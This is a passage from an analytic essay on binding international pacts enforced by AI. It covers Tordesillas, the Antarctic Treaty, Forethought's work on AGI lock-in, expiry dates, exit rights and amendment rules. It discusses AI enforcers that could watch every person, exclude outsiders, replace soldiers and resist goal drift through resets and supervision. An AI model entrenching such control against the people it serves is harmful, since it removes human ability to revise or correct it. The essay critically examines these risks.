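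A much older pact, the Treaty of Tordesillas, divided land that its signatories had hardly seen. Spain and Portugal signed it in June 1494, 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage. Spain could claim what lay west of a line 370 leagues from the Cape Verde islands, and Portugal what lay east of it, except for lands that Christian rulers already held. The tens of millions of people living in the Americas had no say in the treaty.

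The two signatories kept the peace over most of their claims for a long time, although neither could measure longitude well enough to locate the line. When both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands on the far side of the world, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats in 1529 to settle the dispute. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of the new boundary, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far west of the old line. The two countries abandoned the line in 1750.

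Other European powers largely ignored the treaty. Henry VII of England authorised John Cabot to claim unknown lands in 1496, two years after it was signed. French settlers occupied part of Brazil in 1555, and the Dutch held much of its northeast from 1630 to 1654. Spain and Portugal could not police two oceans against rivals with good ships. The peoples of the Americas had no such fleets, and they suffered under a division that stronger outsiders could ignore. Two powers that divided outer space today would face a similar challenge from third countries, unless their enforcer were strong enough to keep everyone else out.

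### What a machine would change

All these human guarantors could lose interest, run short of money or undergo a change of government. A guarantor with a 5% chance of leaving each year has about a one in five chance of remaining after thirty years, and well under a 1% chance after a hundred. A machine with a yearly failure rate of 0.1% would have a 90% chance of lasting a hundred years. An AI enforcer might therefore be able to keep the peace better than the human record suggests, and also to preserve an unjust division for longer.

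The rulers in these cases also needed other people. Lebanese leaders needed fighters, Bosnian leaders need voters and civil servants, and the High Representative's decisions have force only when officials and judges apply them. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, of defying those decisions, and he lost his office. This dependence made the pacts fragile, but it also gave excluded people some way to press for change. None of these cases can show how a pact would develop if neither the rulers nor their enforcer needed other people.

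The first successes of AI enforcement could be misleading too. Rivals who already trust each other fairly well would probably be the first to accept a shared enforcer, and their peace might have lasted without one. A better test would be a pact between rivals who had agreed on terms but failed to carry them out because they had no guarantor, as in Uganda in 1985.

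## Whether a binding agreement can stay open to change

Human guarantors eventually leave, and the parties can then rewrite their terms or fight over them, but an AI enforcer might never leave. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm such an institution.

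### How terms could outlast the people who wrote them

The founders would first have to store their aims without losing any detail. Computers can correct errors by keeping several copies and using the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of becoming wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in 10,000, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

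Written terms leave gaps, so the founders could also train an AI judge on how they would apply each clause in unusual cases. The institution could store the judge and run an unchanged copy whenever a dispute arose. It could then get answers about situations the terms don't cover, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. In the earlier dispute over a computer without chips, the stored judge could tell A and B what they would have wanted when they signed.

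Carrying out the aims is harder, because an AI that works in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a tested state, and having copies with less experience supervise any that need long experience. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies of the judge, present the evidence to each in a different order, and follow the majority. If an argument kept corrupting or dividing the judges, simpler AI systems could learn to recognise it and keep it from reaching them.

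These checks would block well-reasoned changes of mind as well as those caused by faults. An institution trying to prevent any drift could even halt philosophy and technology to avoid questions its founders hadn't considered, and so could never learn that its terms were wrong.

The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. It could spread copies of everything it needed across the Earth and use power sources that would keep working if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun. It would have to stop anyone else from building comparable weapons or founding a rival society in space. Even watching every person individually might be affordable, since renting computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022.

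Finnveden and colleagues think AI could remove the main causes that have brought down earlier regimes.

| Past cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government or something equally broad |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that do not age, or medicine that stops ageing in people |
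| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Dominance too great for an invention to overturn, or an end to major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one succeed | Loyal machines in place of soldiers |

Ageing may matter less than the others. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the two communist powers, but Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Regime insiders remove most dictators who fall, so immortality would do little for a ruler whose colleagues could still depose him.

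Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storing aims and resisting disruption, but less confident about giving AI the right goals and preventing drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They also worry that hackers might find a weakness in a highly centralised world. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating. Over billions of years, a society might meet an alien civilisation at least as strong as itself.

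Will MacAskill extends the argument to treaties in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries could bind themselves indefinitely if each could verify that all military and law-enforcement AI on both sides obeyed the treaty. They would keep the original AI to check its successors, as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton how to interpret their constitution.

A pact need not start out permanent. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses them to become secure for another 20, then another 40. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

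### Doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the inference that something immortal will keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can also live on indefinitely, yet their values change. Software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing permanent values is one in which a single AI very rapidly outgrows everyone else and takes over, and he doubts this will happen.

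Firms and nations are weak evidence about machines, because people run them and people change. Software is a better comparison. An AI enforcer would have to work in a world its designers had never seen, and nobody has run a capable AI system long enough to test the proposed safeguards against drift.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky expects technology to remove many sources of change but is less sure about competition, because societies could still attack each other. Competition might end if one power won outright, if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack, or if the major powers divided the galaxy under an enforceable agreement. Karnofsky admits this part of the argument is underdeveloped. But an AI-enforced pact between rivals is meant to end this kind of competition, so it would remove the source of change that other technology is least likely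 to eliminate.

Even terms that lasted only a century could bind several generations to a mistake. The founders could try to avoid this by choosing in advance how their terms may change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But any such route may also be useful to a signatory that has grown stronger since the signing.

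### Expiry dates

Moorhouse suggests a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Leaders who don't know what their countries will value later, or who don't fully trust the AI systems advising them, would risk less by signing it.

The drawback of a deal that expires is that the next one will reflect the balance of power at that time. Suppose the two powers that can split 10,000 units equally will be able to use nearly all of them only after the first deal ends. By then, one side will have an 80% chance of winning a race for them, and each side is equally likely to be the favorite. Nash's rule would give the favorite 7,850 units and the other side 2,150. With logarithmic utility, each side today would value an even chance of getting either share as much as a guaranteed 4,108 units, compared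 with 5,000 from a permanent split. If the favorite will have a 90% chance of winning, that guaranteed equivalent falls to about 3,190.

A known end date can also weaken the first deal. In the earlier example of retaliation, a permanent pact makes future cooperation worth 90 to each side, so a breach that gains 50 isn't worthwhile. With only seven years left, future cooperation is worth about 47, so the breach becomes worthwhile. With eight years left, both sides expect the pact to collapse the following year, so they have little to lose by breaking it at once. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

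An enforcer with its own weapons could punish breaches until the last day and so prevent this collapse. It would have more trouble with lawful preparation, such as building factories that could switch to making weapons the day after the pact ended.

The parties could avoid a known end date by letting chance decide when the terms reopen. If the terms had a 5% chance of reopening each year, they would last 20 years on average. Future cooperation would always be worth about 59, so a breach that gained 50 would never be worthwhile. But both sides would have reason to stay ready for a negotiation that could come in any year, and the stronger one would still get better terms.

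An expiry date helps outsiders even less, because two rulers who profit from a pact can renew it every 20 years. MacAskill's process suggests that each renewal could make the next one easier.

### What happened to the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. The treaty banned military activity and allowed inspection of every station at any time. No party gave up its claim, but nothing a party did while the treaty was in force could strengthen one. Moorhouse thinks a provision for review after 30 years may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be.

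The states with a vote under *The Antarctic Treaty* can amend it at any time by unanimous agreement, and its review clause does not make any part of it expire. Since 1991, any one of these states has also been able to call a review conference, where a majority can approve an amendment. The amendment takes effect only if every state with a vote ratifies it. If any of them has not ratified it within two years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A dissatisfied state with a vote can therefore force a discussion and may eventually be able to leave, but it cannot impose new terms.

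Many people misunderstood this. According to Beck, in *Fifty years on*, even two diplomats who had worked on the negotiations later wrote that the treaty would last only until 1991. That year, the parties issued a declaration celebrating the treaty. Nobody called a review conference, and the treaty went 60 years without a formal amendment, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

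The parties made changes by adding agreements on seals, marine life and the environment. They also negotiated a treaty to regulate mining, but abandoned it after Australia and France turned against it. In 1991 they banned mining instead. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* notes that many people now believe the ban expires in 2048, which is another case of mistaking a review date for an expiry date. Any change requested then would need a majority that included three quarters of the states that were parties in 1991, according to the New Zealand magazine The Listener. Those early members would therefore still have extra influence over changes more than half a century later.

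The treaty shows that a review date need not start a race. If a review fails, the old terms continue, so a state gains little by causing deadlock. Activity under the treaty also cannot strengthen a territorial claim. Rivals in AI could copy that rule on paper, but extra chips would make a party stronger whatever the terms of their agreement. The stakes in Antarctica were also much lower, because no party could have dominated the world by taking the continent. Beck quotes the British official John Heap, who said the parties gained little from the treaty but had a lot to lose without it.

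### Leaving the agreement

The right to leave is less dangerous if the old terms otherwise continue. Suppose A and B hold 5,000 units each, and A's chance of winning a race rises to 80%. If the pact had expired, A could have used those odds to bargain for 7,850 units. Under a continuing pact, A can only threaten to leave, and leaving is worth 1,585 units to it, far less than the 5,000 it already has, so B can safely refuse to change the terms. A's threat becomes believable only when its chance of winning passes about 92%. At 95%, the race is worth 6,310 units to A, and B would have to offer at least that much to keep A in the pact.

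A right to leave therefore protects the weaker side against moderate changes in power, but not against the near-certain victory that an intelligence explosion might bring. This protection also depends on A being risk-averse. If A valued every unit equally, it would leave as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. A long notice period would give B time to prepare, though A could use that time to extend its lead.

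### Capping the commitment

Parties could limit their commitments to a small part of what they expect to own. Moorhouse suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so that a foolish deal could not ruin anyone. This limit would also suit individual rulers and company heads who fear they will later want something different.

A capped deal can keep much of the benefit of insurance, because most of that benefit comes from making sure the loser has something. If the two powers guarantee each other 500 of the 10,000 units and race for the other 9,000, the winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 500. At even odds, that is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 2,179 units, compared with 100 if they race for everything.

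But the cap leaves 90% of the resources to whoever wins the race, not to wiser people in the future. To keep the choice open, the parties would have to stop anyone from taking those resources until they had agreed on what to do with them. They would need an enforcer as strong as the one for a full settlement, and a rule for making the later decision.

### Letting a later judge cancel the deal

Moorhouse also suggests that the parties could agree to cancel their deal if a chosen future AI model decides that it was badly conceived. The model would have to assess whether the deal was reasonable given what people could have known when it was made. Otherwise the stronger side could escape the deal just because it turned out not to need the insurance it provided. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't usually enough. A future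 model might apply a broader test.

A stored copy of the original judge would be loyal to the founders but would share their ignorance. A newer model would know more, but the winner might have trained it. One check from *AGI and Lock-in* could help. The newer model would explain its reasoning to an older one, which could object if the newer model had abandoned a principle the founders never wanted broken. The terms could then change when the older model could follow the argument, but any mistake the founders had treated as a principle would remain.

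Another drawback of cancelling a deal is that each side is left with whatever it can secure without one. If A is now far ahead, B may be better off with a bad deal than with none, and A has reason to tell the judge that the deal was foolish. B would be safer with a judge that could correct particular terms within fixed limits than with one that could only cancel the whole deal.

### Three principals and two amendment rules

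Suppose A, B and C share an income of 90 a year equally, and their pact bans a technology that they wrongly thought was dangerous. Lifting the ban would raise the total to 120. A and B would gain, but C would lose a little. The table compares this with two other amendments.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Outsiders | If all three must agree | If two of three can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present terms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | | |
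| Lift the ban | 50 | 45 | 25 | 0 | C blocks it unless paid | Passes |
| Take C's share | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | C blocks it | Passes |
| Give 15 to outsiders | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 | Fails if one objects | Passes if two are willing |

Under the unanimous rule, C is safe from theft, and A and B can still lift the ban by paying C at least 5. A and B would gain 35 together, so C may hold out for much more. If each of the three insists on half of the 30 left after C receives 5, their demands add up to 45 and the ban stays. With two-thirds voting, A and B can correct the mistake at once, but they can also rob C, as two of the three keyholders could.

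A mixed rule might do better. Two of the three could amend the pact as long as nobody fell below 25. They could lift the ban or help outsiders, but A and B could take no more than 5 from C. The limit has to refer to the original shares, because if each amendment could cut C's current share by a tenth, ten amendments would reduce it from 30 to about 10. Changing the limit would also need unanimous consent, so part of the original bargain would remain fixed. The limit would become impossible to meet if the total fell below 75.

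Two rivals must both agree to any amendment, since a pact that either could amend alone would protect neither. Each can therefore block the correction of any mistake that benefits it. Among co-rulers, a veto also gives the others a reason to murder whoever holds it. They would need a rule that passes a dead ruler's vote to a successor whom the survivors cannot choose.

### Revision on behalf of outsiders

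All of these methods let signatories seek changes, but the people with the most reason to want changes may never have signed. Under *The Antarctic Treaty*, a state that joins later has a vote only while it does substantial scientific research on the continent, such as by setting up a station. Poorer states may be unable to afford such research.

Malaysia raised Antarctica at the United Nations in the early 1980s. Antigua and Barbuda told the UN that world opinion opposed management by "an exclusive club", but did not expect the Antarctic Treaty's members to give the continent up. *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005* (Beck, 2006) records that the UN debated the subject every year at first, then every two years, and later every three. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) describes Malaysia's move from challenging the treaty system to working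 with its members. By its sixtieth anniversary, the treaty had 54 parties, including China and India, and the group managing Antarctica had brought in some of its critics without giving up control.

The Antarctic Treaty's members had some reason to welcome other states, because an excluded state with ships could go to Antarctica anyway. An AI enforcer able to keep everyone else out would remove that reason, so outsiders would need a formal right to seek changes to the agreement. For instance, an elected representative might be able to call a review or bring a complaint to the agreement's judge.

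Outsiders could also have a vote. If they had a fourth vote in the example and amendments needed three of the four, A and B could give them 15 over C's objection. A and B could no longer take C's share by themselves, but they might offer the outsiders part of it in return for their support, so the limit on how far anyone's share can fall would still be necessary.

Future generations are harder to represent. MacAskill warns that rulers may one day be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that succeed them. A vote would then mean little, because the rulers would have designed the voters to approve. To keep revision possible, the pact would have to ban its signatories from designing their subjects' loyalties.

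The parties to an AI-enforced agreement have little reason to accept limits on it once machines have replaced their soldiers and taxpayers. Outsiders are more likely to win a right to revise the agreement later if they seek it before the agreement takes effect, while the negotiators still need them.
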